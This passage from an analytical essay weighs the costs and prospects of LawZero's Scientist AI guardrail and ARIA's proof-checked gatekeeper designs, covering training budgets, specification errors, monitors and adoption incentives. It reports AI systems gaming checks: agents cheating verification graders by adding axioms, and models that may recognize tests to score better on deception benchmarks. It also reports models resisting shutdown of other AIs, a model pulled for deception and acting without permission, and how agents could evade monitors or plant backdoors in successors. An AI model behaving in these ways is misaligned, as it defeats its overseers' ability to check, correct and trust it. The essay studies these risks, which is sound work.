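| The governments' whole commitment, with no staff | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $215 million |
| A run the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |

(The last figure is higher than Epoch AI's $490 million because renting chips costs more than owning them.)

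Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. LawZero could therefore afford two training runs of that size over four years if it did no other experiments. More realistically, it could train many small models and one of moderate size.

Scientist AI would also need more computation per token than the rule includes, because the Explainer and the Predictor must process hidden statements during training. If this makes training five times as expensive, the small model would cost $1.75 million, which LawZero can still afford. The same increase would add billions of dollars to the cost of a full-scale model.

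Preparing the data would add to the cost. Bengio says engineers can decide whether to treat a source as verified for a whole database at a time, so nobody has to sort individual statements by hand. But if a 7-billion-parameter model has to read all 6 trillion tokens and write out as many again in tagged form, at two operations per parameter for each token, it will use 1.7 × 10²³ operations, two-thirds as many as training the small model. The overhead would be proportionally smaller in a larger project, because the model that rewrites the data doesn't have to grow with the model trained on it.

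### The case that the gap is decisive

Bengio agrees that LawZero can't close the gap alone. He told 80,000 Hours that even hundreds of millions of dollars would be "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' resources, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He plans to build a proof of concept and then persuade others to pay for the large version.

Governments are one possible source of funding, since he would like a coalition of countries to pay for the most advanced systems. Ten more commitments the size of the first would supply about $2.2 billion. That might pay for one full-scale run, but not for the research leading up to it or for a second attempt.

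A new method probably takes more attempts to get right than an established one. Frontier companies have spent years and many billions of dollars learning how to keep an ordinary training run stable, which data to use and when to stop. LawZero can borrow much of that knowledge, but it still has to find out how often the Explainer should run, how heavily to penalize inconsistent probabilities, and whether settings that work in a small model also work in a large one. A frontier company can test several answers to questions like these at once.

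The companies also employ thousands of people, far more than LawZero, and can offer them shares that may become very valuable. At LawZero, $150 million in salaries for a much smaller staff would take up about 70 percent of the governments' commitment. By comparison, Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the major models they examined.

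Better-funded companies also have access to data that is not publicly available. Those that run popular agents collect records every day of the kind that Bengio wants for training, while LawZero has no comparable product. LawZero could pay to run other developers' agents and generate its own records, but many companies' terms restrict using their models' output to develop competing systems.

Running a successful product could cost more than training it. Suppose a guardrail with 7 billion parameters checks 100 million actions a day and reads 50,000 tokens of context each time:

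2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 50,000 × 10⁸ = 7 × 10²² operations a day

Running the guardrail for less than four days would use as much computation as training it. Running it all year would cost $35 million at the prices above, as much as LawZero had raised from donors by the spring. Each check would cost a tenth of a cent, so customers could easily pay for it. But a model that small probably couldn't follow what a frontier agent was doing. A guardrail 100 times as large would cost about 10 cents a check and $3.5 billion a year.

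Sales are unlikely to finance a frontier competitor either. Patriquin cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that worldwide sales of AI trust, risk and security products will reach US$21 billion a year by 2035. Anthropic earned nearly that much in one quarter of 2026. A tenth of that market would bring LawZero $2.1 billion a year, slightly more than the estimated cost of one frontier training run today.

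### The case that it isn't

LawZero can still find out whether its method works by comparing two models of the same size trained on the same data, even if another developer has a model that cost 2,000 times as much. Even at $1.75 million each, LawZero could train 20 small models for $35 million. It could also train models of several sizes to see whether any advantage in honesty, or any loss of capability, grows with scale.

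An experiment on a small model can't fully test the new method, because models of this size are poor at long tasks and complicated deception and so may have little bad behavior to remove. But if the method failed even at this scale, LawZero would have learned that for little money.

Fine-tuning is one way to work with larger models. For an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10 billion tokens of tagged data, the rule gives 2.4 × 10²² operations, or about $33,000 of computing. Using ten times as much data would still cost less than training the small model from scratch.

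Bengio hopes to see deception fall steadily as fine-tuning continues. The experiment would be cheap and informative, but he concedes that fine-tuning a model that has already had ordinary pretraining loses the mathematical guarantee. He also told 80,000 Hours that most of the open-weight models LawZero had tried lost points on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on anything. He suspects their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. LawZero will therefore have trouble showing that its own method doesn't reduce capability, however much computing power it has.

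The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so LawZero doesn't have to pay for a strong base model as long as other developers keep publishing theirs. Training a model to a given capability is also getting cheaper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, even if chips got no cheaper, a model that costs $490 million to train today would cost about $61 million in two years, which LawZero could just about afford.

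This helps a latecomer reach a fixed standard, but the frontier companies benefit from the same improvements. If the length of task that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in those two years. The older standard may be good enough for a research tool or a specialized guardrail, but I doubt many buyers would accept it in a general-purpose agent.

 

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a smaller competitor, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the gap in research computing is narrower than it looks, because large companies use so much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. This is a fair point about headline spending, but a limited one, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on serving customers in 2024 and $5 billion on computing for research.

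ARIA is in a much better position because it doesn't need to train a frontier model. At £150,000 per person-year, its £59 million pays for about 390 person-years of work. The seL4 kernel and its proof took 13 person-years, so the budget would cover 30 projects of that size even without AI. ARIA can also pay retail prices to use models that frontier companies paid to train. At $16 for a job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output, £1 million buys more than 80,000 attempts at writing code or proofs.

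People's time is harder to replace. Ammann's programme funded a team led by the start-up HASH to study pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then modelled the processes mathematically and looked for useful applications. Cheaper AI may speed up the modelling, but somebody still has to find out how the supply chain works and get companies to try the result.

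### Investors have paid for other departures

A general refusal to fund untested ways of building AI doesn't explain LawZero's small budget, because private investors have put far more money into at least two other attempts.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, the second round at a reported valuation of $32 billion. The $3 billion total is about 14 times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. The company had no product when it raised the money, and it has made almost no information about its method public, so outsiders can't tell how far that method departs from the usual approach.

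Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is taking a more clearly different approach. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new investment. He thinks that models trained mainly to predict text will never reach human-level intelligence, and he wants to train networks to predict how the physical world changes. He calls these networks world models. They learn from data, whereas people write ARIA's world models in a form that a verifier can use. LeCun also expects his systems to be easier to control, though investors presumably care more that they might do things current models can't.

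The difference in funding has more to do with legal form than with fame, since Bengio is as well known as either of them. Investors in Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs own shares that could become worth many times what they paid, while a nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, ran into the same limit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars.

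LawZero could do the same, but it would lose some of the protection from market pressure that it sought by becoming a nonprofit. Its aims might not appeal to investors anyway. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that his team would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

Investors might also doubt that Scientist AI would be capable enough to sell. Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs show that a famous researcher can raise a billion dollars for an unproven method, at least when investors stand to profit from it. Their fundraising doesn't show that either company's method works, and it can't rule out that investors have this doubt about Scientist AI.

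The frontier companies could pay for a full-scale test more easily than anyone. At $1.6 billion, one run would cost Anthropic less than a tenth of its quarterly revenue. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the frontier companies are short of attention, not money. Patriquin reports that LawZero is considering partnerships with companies that could build the method into their existing models, such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer valued at US$6.8 billion.

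## Can these designs be built from frontier models without losing their point?

A company such as Cohere could try LawZero's training method on a model it already owns, for far less than the cost of a new one. ARIA's programme also relies on frontier models, which ARIA expects to write most of the code and proofs. But both designs began from the view that nobody should have to trust a frontier model, so anything they take from one could weaken the case for them, and how much depends on what they take.

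| What a project takes from another developer's model | What survives of the safety claim |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | Better behavior in tests, without the theorem |
| Help with preparing training data | The theorem, but only relative to the prepared data |
| Proofs | All of it |
| Specifications and world models | As much as people can confirm by other means |

### Starting from someone else's weights

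Fine-tuning an existing model gives up the mathematical guarantee, as the bound C × R in the theorem by Bengio and colleagues shows. R is the share of dangerous networks while the weights are still random, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. A model that someone else has trained can fit into this calculation in two ways.

One option is to count the other developer's training as part of LawZero's own. The weights then start out random and R stays the same, but C has to cover everything the other developer did. That may include reinforcement learning, which LawZero excludes so that it can argue C is small.

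LawZero could avoid this by starting from a base model, which has had pretraining but no reinforcement learning, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it might. But he thinks pretraining also causes trouble. He pointed to models that disobey instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. It's hard to see what reward would explain this, but people protect others like themselves, and the models learned from what people wrote.

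The other way is to start counting from the downloaded weights. C then covers only LawZero's training, but R no longer describes random networks. Every starting network is a copy of one capable model, perhaps with a little noise added. Without the noise, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that training only reaches networks that had some chance of occurring at the start. The copies would share most of the original's behavior. Suppose that 5 percent of them were dangerous at some level of loss and that C was 1,000. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of a dangerous Predictor would then be 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

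The paper's simpler result, about a Predictor trained with enough computing power, doesn't depend on the starting weights, so in theory it still holds for a fine-tuned model. But nobody knows how much computing power is enough, and it could be as much as training from scratch would take.

LawZero still expects a measurable fall in deception. It would continue the model's training on tagged data, for example by having it predict past events from information that was available beforehand, and would never reward it for results in the world. Bengio says the plan gives an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero would have a rough guardrail early on, when the mathematics probably doesn't apply, and a better-founded one later if there is time.

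That seems a sensible way to deal with an unknown deadline. But it means LawZero is making the same kind of claim that frontier companies make about their own safety training, which is that the model behaved better when tested. If the model can recognize tests, it could score better on a deception benchmark without becoming more honest.

A fine-tuned guardrail might still be valuable because it differs from the agent it checks. Wiblin said that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had decided to use its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He thought that even a much less intelligent judge would help if it were built very differently, and Bengio agreed. A guardrail that starts from the agent's own weights is hardly independent of the agent. One that starts from another company's weights is more independent, but less so than one trained from scratch, because both companies' models learned from much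 the same text.

If fine-tuning succeeds, Bengio could also find it harder to get funding for a full-scale version, because customers who are happy with the cheaper fine-tuned model have less reason to pay for a mathematical guarantee.

### Letting a frontier model prepare the data

LawZero could instead train a model from random weights on data a frontier model has prepared. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what, when and where, and draw up a conservative list of verified facts with some human oversight. Bengio said this was the plan.

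No weights pass from the labeling model to the Predictor, so the argument about random networks still applies. But the theorem measures danger against the Bayesian posterior, which depends on the tagged records. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that nobody has curated those records adversarially. They expect tagging to give some protection against planted falsehoods, but they don't rule out attacks on the tagging itself.

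In the example of the town with the lead rumor, suppose the labeling model marks one of the thousand posts as an established fact. Training treats factual statements as certain, so the probability of dangerous lead becomes 100 percent and no water test can lower it.

Bengio's view that a few errors won't matter is plausible if the errors are scattered across unrelated subjects. A labeling model with a consistent bias is more dangerous, even if it makes fewer mistakes. If it mislabeled only statements about the safety of AI systems like itself, its overall error rate would be tiny, but the Predictor would be wrong on the questions a guardrail uses it to answer.

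Spot checks would probably miss this. If people check 3,000 random records and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. But a dataset of 6 trillion tokens, at 30 tokens a record, contains 200 billion records, so there could still be almost 200 million mistakes.

Program outputs and theorems, which make up most of the factual statements, have a better defense. Ordinary software can rerun the program or recheck the proof, whoever supplied it. LawZero could let the labeling model use the factual form only when such a check had succeeded. This wouldn't work for scientific measurements, which can be noisy or even fraudulent, and Bengio would perhaps give those a form of their own. The labeling model could still misreport who said something, or leave things out. Comparing the work of two labeling models from different developers would catch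 some of these errors, as long as the models didn't share a bias.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the Predictor would still be unlikely to develop hidden goals of its own. But it could pick up a frontier model's mistakes from the records, and it would then repeat them without intending to deceive.

### Why a proof needs no trust and a specification does

ARIA's design used untrusted AI from the start. For proofs, this doesn't make the design less safe, because a small checker tests each step against fixed rules and rejects a false proof regardless of what wrote it. People only have to trust the checker and make sure it checked the right statement.

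Getting the specification right is much harder to delegate. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts numbers, with a specification and a proof. The AI specifies that the output must be in ascending order, and supplies a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the proof is valid and the checker accepts it.

The specification left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. This requirement is easy to get wrong, even for someone trying to get it right. The table adds requirements one at a time and, after each one, gives an output that would still be acceptable for the input 5, 3, 5, 7.

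| Requirements so far | An acceptable output |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output also appears in the input | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Every number in the input also appears in the output | 3, 3, 5, 7 |
| Each number appears as often in the output as in the input | 3, 5, 5, 7 |

Only the last version forces the right answer, and it still allows a program that takes a year to produce it.

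The earlier versions aren't what the company wanted, but a proof checker can't reject them because they are mathematically valid. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, and that checking specifications has therefore become the main bottleneck.

Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the items two lists share. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But it didn't require the result to include every shared item, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

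Researchers found that gap with an automated test that needs only some examples of right answers. A good specification should accept each right answer and reject an altered version of it. In the sorting example, changing 3, 5, 5, 7 to 3, 3, 5, 7 would show that the fourth version fails this test. Another method is to show users the cases where several candidate programs give different results and ask which result they meant. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. Both methods still need a person who knows the right answer.

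Even the user may not know whether a world model is correct. The pump in the water tank example adds 0.5 metres a minute. If an AI wrote 0.4 into the world model, the verifier would accept a controller that ran the pump whenever the gauge showed less than 9.4 metres. The true level could then be almost 9.6 metres, and one more minute of pumping could raise it to nearly 10.1 and overflow the tank. Somebody would have to measure how fast the pump raises the water level to find the mistake.

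An AI with a hidden purpose would therefore do better to tamper with the specification or the world model than with the proof. In her thesis for ARIA, Ammann accepts that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the proofs, and part of the programme pays for tools that help people write and audit them. Other AI systems can help by looking for bad programs that meet the specification. Nobody has to trust these systems either, because anyone can check a bad program once it is found. But if they find none, that may only mean they didn't look hard enough.

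### How well AI now writes proofs

The most impressive example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, about 35 times as many as the proof of seL4. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

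They ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They worked from an inert export of the files so that malicious code in the originals couldn't interfere. Nobody had to follow the whole argument before it could be checked. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

The statement had to be checked separately, because a small error there could have made the problem trivial. For example, a version that covered only zeros with a real part above 1 would be true because there are none. People had already written the formal statement for Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes, but most software has no such statement written in advance. Reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version,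 according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

AI is also getting much better at proofs about software. In 2025, Tegmark reported a 27 percent success rate for Lean, counting a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model, GPT-5, managed 17.9 percent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Lean is harder than Dafny, which leaves much of the reasoning to automatic solvers. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents without special tools could solve between 93 and 100 of 100 Lean tasks from a different benchmark, VeriSoftBench. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and the other 400 may be harder.

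Researchers can now verify quite difficult algorithms this way. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a team used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, and people reviewed the work. One of the algorithms tests whether a network would stay connected after losing any two nodes.

Larger pieces of software are harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total, and 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, met 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The unproved specifications tended to depend on facts about the whole project, which an agent could prove only after building a library of shared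 intermediate results. Both models are older than the current frontier, so these scores are probably out of date.

Some agents cheated. Of the specifications GPT-5.5 failed to prove, 14 percent failed because the grader rejected its attempt as cheating. One trick the grader screens for is adding an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. An agent that can add its own axioms can prove anything, so whoever runs the checker has to fix the list of allowed axioms in advance.

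Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet or contradicted another. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't expose a specification that is too weak, like the one for sorting, because a program can easily meet it.

A high success rate can therefore mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on simple programming tasks, using an earlier team's method. On one set of tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs came with no formal claim about their output, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9 percent came with a claim that referred to a property defined in a separate specification. The earlier method hadn't asked for such claims,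 so the model wasn't cheating by leaving them out.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15 percent on another. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, but the tests can't rule out others.

A correct program can also be useless if it takes too much time or memory to run. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. Only six of the 52 passed the problems' original tests, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The researchers had translated the programs into Python before testing them, which may account for some of the slowness. But Ye and colleagues also found agents replacing an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct.

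### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's programme originally had three technical areas, and only one of them still has roughly its original purpose.

| Original area | Original purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages, software and interfaces for world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA widened it and renamed it "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | Specialized AI that could use the scaffolding | ARIA canceled it in November 2025 |
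| Applications | Products built on gatekeeper AI, in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity in 2026 |

The machine-learning area was going to give £18 million to a single nonprofit with strong governance and security. Ammann's programme offered up to five teams funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select none of them. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same thing. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop would arrive "by default". In the interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he recalls that its chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately and the chief executive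 quickly agreed.

The £18 million went to the tools, which Dalrymple now intended for more than their original focus, systems that control physical equipment. He added software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge. As a first demonstration, he suggested a verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. He cited HACMS as a precedent. Its former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

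ARIA then changed the applications area, which had aimed to show that companies could use AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general-purpose chat service. That aim relied on the hypothesis that developers might decide not to make high-risk AI openly available. In a 2026 update, Ammann's programme said that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can also use the dangerous model without it. ARIA dropped the planned second round of funding for physical systems, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as the programme shifted towards applications.

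Her May 2026 thesis set out the new plan in full, with tooling and applications as the two remaining areas. It also cites fading hopes of international agreement on gatekeepers. By then ARIA had committed all its tooling money but still had some left for applications. It now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team of attackers tries to break each system.

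### Did frontier AI overtake the paradigm?

This can easily be read as a defeat, because ARIA set out to change how the world deploys powerful AI and now makes tools for people who use ordinary frontier models. It also depends on those models staying cooperative. Ammann writes that the approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The checker would reject any false proof from an uncooperative model, but the model could still fail to find valid proofs.

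The more favorable reading is that ARIA kept the half of the design that improves whenever frontier models do. The checker can stay small while other companies pay to improve the models that write proofs for it. Dalrymple expects those companies to benefit too. They want hard new tasks for training their models, and a proof checker provides a reward that is difficult to cheat because a proof, unlike a set of tests, has to cover every case. ARIA releases its tools as open source so that companies can train on them, which should make future models better at using them.

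So far, the results mostly support Dalrymple's decision. Frontier models did learn to write long proofs without ARIA's help, and a team with £18 million would have struggled to keep up with them. The original plan wasn't very independent of frontier models either, since Ammann's thesis describes the £18 million as money for fine-tuning, which requires an already trained model.

But progress in frontier models is not by itself giving ARIA its original design. Work by Vempaty and colleagues suggests that this progress isn't also producing good specifications, even for small programs. And however good models become at proofs, a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI would still need a definition of harm. The favorable reading fits secure software well, but the defeat seems real for the more ambitious goal of building such a gatekeeper.

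### When the best model isn't available

A frontier company can decide at any time that outsiders may not use its best model. This risk seems especially high in cybersecurity, because a model that can verify a firewall can probably also find the holes in one, so developers have good reason to be careful about who can use it. Outsiders also may not know whether they have access to the best model. When Alpöge announced his proof, he didn't say which version of Claude he had used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted, so other teams couldn't tell whether they had access to the same one.

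Finished work would be safe. Nobody can take back weights that LawZero has downloaded or data that a model has tagged, and a proof stays valid without the model that wrote it. But software changes, and most changes to verified code need new proofs, which ARIA's teams would have to write with open-weight models. If those models were eight months behind the frontier, and the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, they could handle tasks about a quarter as long as frontier models could. The teams would get less done, but what they finished would be just as secure, provided the specifications were right.

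The consequences would be worse for a Scientist AI guardrail, because it has to understand what the most capable agents are doing. If LawZero fine-tuned one from an open-weight model, it would start out months behind the agents it was supposed to check. Only the developer of a restricted model could build a guardrail from equally capable weights, and that developer would have to want one. A guardrail built this way would also be closely related to the agent it checked.

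## Who would have reason to adopt a safer design?

Bengio thinks frontier companies would want a safer design if it didn't put them behind their competitors. He told 80,000 Hours that taking risks is "locally rational" for them, because a company that refuses to release a dangerous model drops out of the race and loses its influence. He expects that most companies would adopt a technique that offered both safety and capability for commercial reasons, though Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost.

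### How small the safety tax must be

Made-up numbers can illustrate the cost a laboratory could accept. Two laboratories, A and B, share a market worth 100 points a year. Each chooses between the ordinary design and a safer one.

- The ordinary design causes accidents. In an average year they cost its developer 6 points in lawsuits, paused training and canceled releases. They also cost the other laboratory 6 points, because customers and regulators lose patience with the whole industry.
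- The safer design causes no accidents, but each percent of safety tax costs its developer 1 point in extra computing. If the other laboratory keeps the ordinary design, each percent also sends it 1 point's worth of the developer's customers.

With a tax of 10 percent, these are the payoffs, with A's first:

| | B keeps the ordinary design | B adopts the safer design |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ordinary design | 38, 38 | 54, 24 |
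| A adopts the safer design | 24, 54 | 40, 40 |

A and B each do better with the ordinary design, whatever the other does. They therefore both end up with 38, although each would have 40 if both switched. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Bengio also uses for the real race.

A laboratory that switches alone saves 6 points in accidents and loses 2 points for each percent of tax, so it gains only if the tax is below 3 percent. If both switch, each saves 12 points and loses 1 point for each percent, so both gain if the tax is below 12 percent. Between 3 and 12 percent, both would gain from switching together, but neither will switch without an agreement or a law.

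The 3 percent limit also holds only if the safer design prevents every accident. If it prevents half of them, the limit falls to 1.5 percent. If a laboratory thinks the design has only a one-in-five chance of working, the limit is 0.6 percent. LawZero could therefore encourage adoption as much by showing that Scientist AI works as by making it cheaper.

The table leaves out that real laboratories can watch each other and respond. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than the previous model and more likely to go ahead without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic could now hold back its own next large models in return. By December, both companies had released newer models.

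OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. This shows that a laboratory will accept a delay when the less safe model is also a worse product. It is much weaker evidence of what a laboratory would do if the less safe model sold better.

### The monitors that laboratories already run

Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent would double the computing required, because the developer would have to train two models. Bengio said this was roughly right, although he expects the guardrail to need less computing than the agent because it specializes in predicting harm.

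The running cost depends on how much the guardrail writes. At Fable 5.2's prices, a job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output costs $16. A guardrail with the same prices would add 60 percent to the bill if it read all 1.2 million tokens, for $9.60, and returned only a few numbers, for almost nothing. If it also wrote 200,000 tokens of reasoning, it would cost another $8, bringing the increase to 110 percent. Both increases are far above the limits in the payoff example.

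But laboratories already pay for some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Replacing a full-size monitor with a Scientist AI of the same size would add little or nothing to the running cost, though the laboratory would still have to pay to train it.

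A laboratory would also want evidence that the replacement monitor was better. Bengio objects that a smarter agent can find the weaknesses of a small monitor. Full-size monitors are usually agents themselves, and he compares them to prison guards who might be corrupt. This is a good reason to want a different kind of monitor. But while a laboratory can measure how often its current monitor catches planted misbehavior, it has no Scientist AI to compare that monitor with.

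Companies might not try even a cheap and effective design. Bengio concludes from conversations with people inside the leading companies that attention is scarcer there than money. The companies put their effort into small improvements to their current approach, and a different one would need its own people and code. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved 20 percent of its staff to such a project would fall behind if the project failed. Partly for this reason, LawZero is starting with a guardrail, which a company can add without changing how it builds its models. Laboratories have a simpler reason to use the open-source tools that ARIA funds. These tools would supply hard training tasks without making the laboratories' products worse.

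The laboratories' customers could also install the guardrail themselves. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero wants the guardrail to check models such as Claude and Gemini and to give more control to the people who deploy them. A bank could use one without waiting for Anthropic or Google to change anything. But a guardrail installed by customers would not check the agents that laboratories use for their own AI research. Bengio thinks deception would be especially dangerous in that research, because an agent could plant backdoors in its successors.

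### Companies that are behind

Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the current approach might be more willing to bet on another. Suppose a new design has a 10 percent chance of working and would gain a company 30 percentage points of market share if it did. A market leader that neglects its existing models to pursue the design loses 10 points if it fails, so the leader's expected change is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 10 = −6 points. A company with a 2 percent share can't lose more than 2 points, so its expected change is at least 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 points.

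Bengio called the idea plausible, but neither of them named a candidate. The leaders could also wait for somebody else to show that the design works and then copy it, since LawZero publishes its theory and Bengio stresses that the method works with existing networks and training techniques. If copying cut the winner's gain from 30 points to 10, the smaller company's expected result would fall to −0.8. Quick copying would be good for safety, but it would remove much of the reason to go first.

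Cohere, which LawZero sees as a possible partner, is the most concrete candidate to adopt a safer design. Its strategy differs from OpenAI's. BetaKit's *Canada's AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) reports that Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors and sells models that run on customers' own computers. Cohere's chief executive says the company can't see the data or switch the models off.

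Customers who pay for that kind of control might also pay for an honest model. But Cohere's Command A models suit businesses with limited hardware because they run on just two AI chips, and a guardrail of the same size would need about two more. Cohere's customers can also already buy protection from HiddenLayer, a security company that announced in June that its software would defend Cohere's agents against hidden instructions, data leaks and malicious use of their tools (HiddenLayer, 2026). These are mainly attacks by outsiders, so LawZero would have to convince the same customers that an agent's own goals are a risk worth paying to reduce.

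### Banks, navies and power grids

Regulated industries already have to show that their systems are safe, so they seem like natural customers for a safer design, but much of what they currently ask for has little to do with how an AI was trained. A Cohere executive says in HiddenLayer's announcement that regulated industries and governments adopt only agents that are "sovereign, secure, and fully under their control". For Bell, a telecommunications company that uses Cohere, this means that nobody abroad can see its data or decide what it runs.

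Defense is similar. Cohere has two contracts with the Royal Canadian Navy and is working with the defense company Thales on naval uses of AI, according to Mondaq's *Cohere Joins Forces With Thales Canada To Advance Defence-Focused AI*. The work includes keeping ships ready for service. An ordinary model running on the navy's own computers could meet that need.

The evidence of demand for monitoring is stronger. In a survey by the security company NetFoundry, more than a third of respondents said they struggled to monitor AI agents, and concern was highest in finance. Only 15 percent were very confident that their existing security tools could protect their AI systems, as Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) reports. NetFoundry sells products to address these problems, so it had an interest in the result.

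Security teams are also cautious about using agents in their own work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reports on a survey by another vendor, Flashpoint, in which 25 percent of teams were using agents for defense, 20 percent were running pilots, 35 percent were considering it and 20 percent had no plans. One respondent said that an agent that is confidently wrong is worse than a slow one. A Scientist AI that reported its own uncertainty would suit a buyer with this concern, if its estimates were accurate.

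Andrew Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people trust a bridge because an engineer approved the drawings, inspectors check it, and a professional body can end an engineer's career over a bad calculation. AI has nothing comparable yet. If he's right, regulated buyers need somebody to be accountable for the AI, and a better model alone won't provide that.

ARIA's approach fits this need more closely, because a company could include a proof in the evidence it submits to its regulator. The programme looks for uses in fields such as energy and transport that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At £150,000 per person-year, the 13 person-years spent on seL4 would cost about £2 million, so even several proofs of that size could be worthwhile. But Ammann points out that a proof has value only if other people will rely on it. Here, the regulator would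 have to accept the specification and trust that the proof matches the system in use.

### Insurers

An insurer could encourage companies to adopt a safer design by charging them less if they do, or by refusing to cover agents without one. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to provide insurers with evidence about AI risks, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She also says that standard cybersecurity measures didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents.

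Her claim about exclusions holds better for some policies than others. In January 2026, an organization that drafts standard wording for American insurers published exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to use them. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI.

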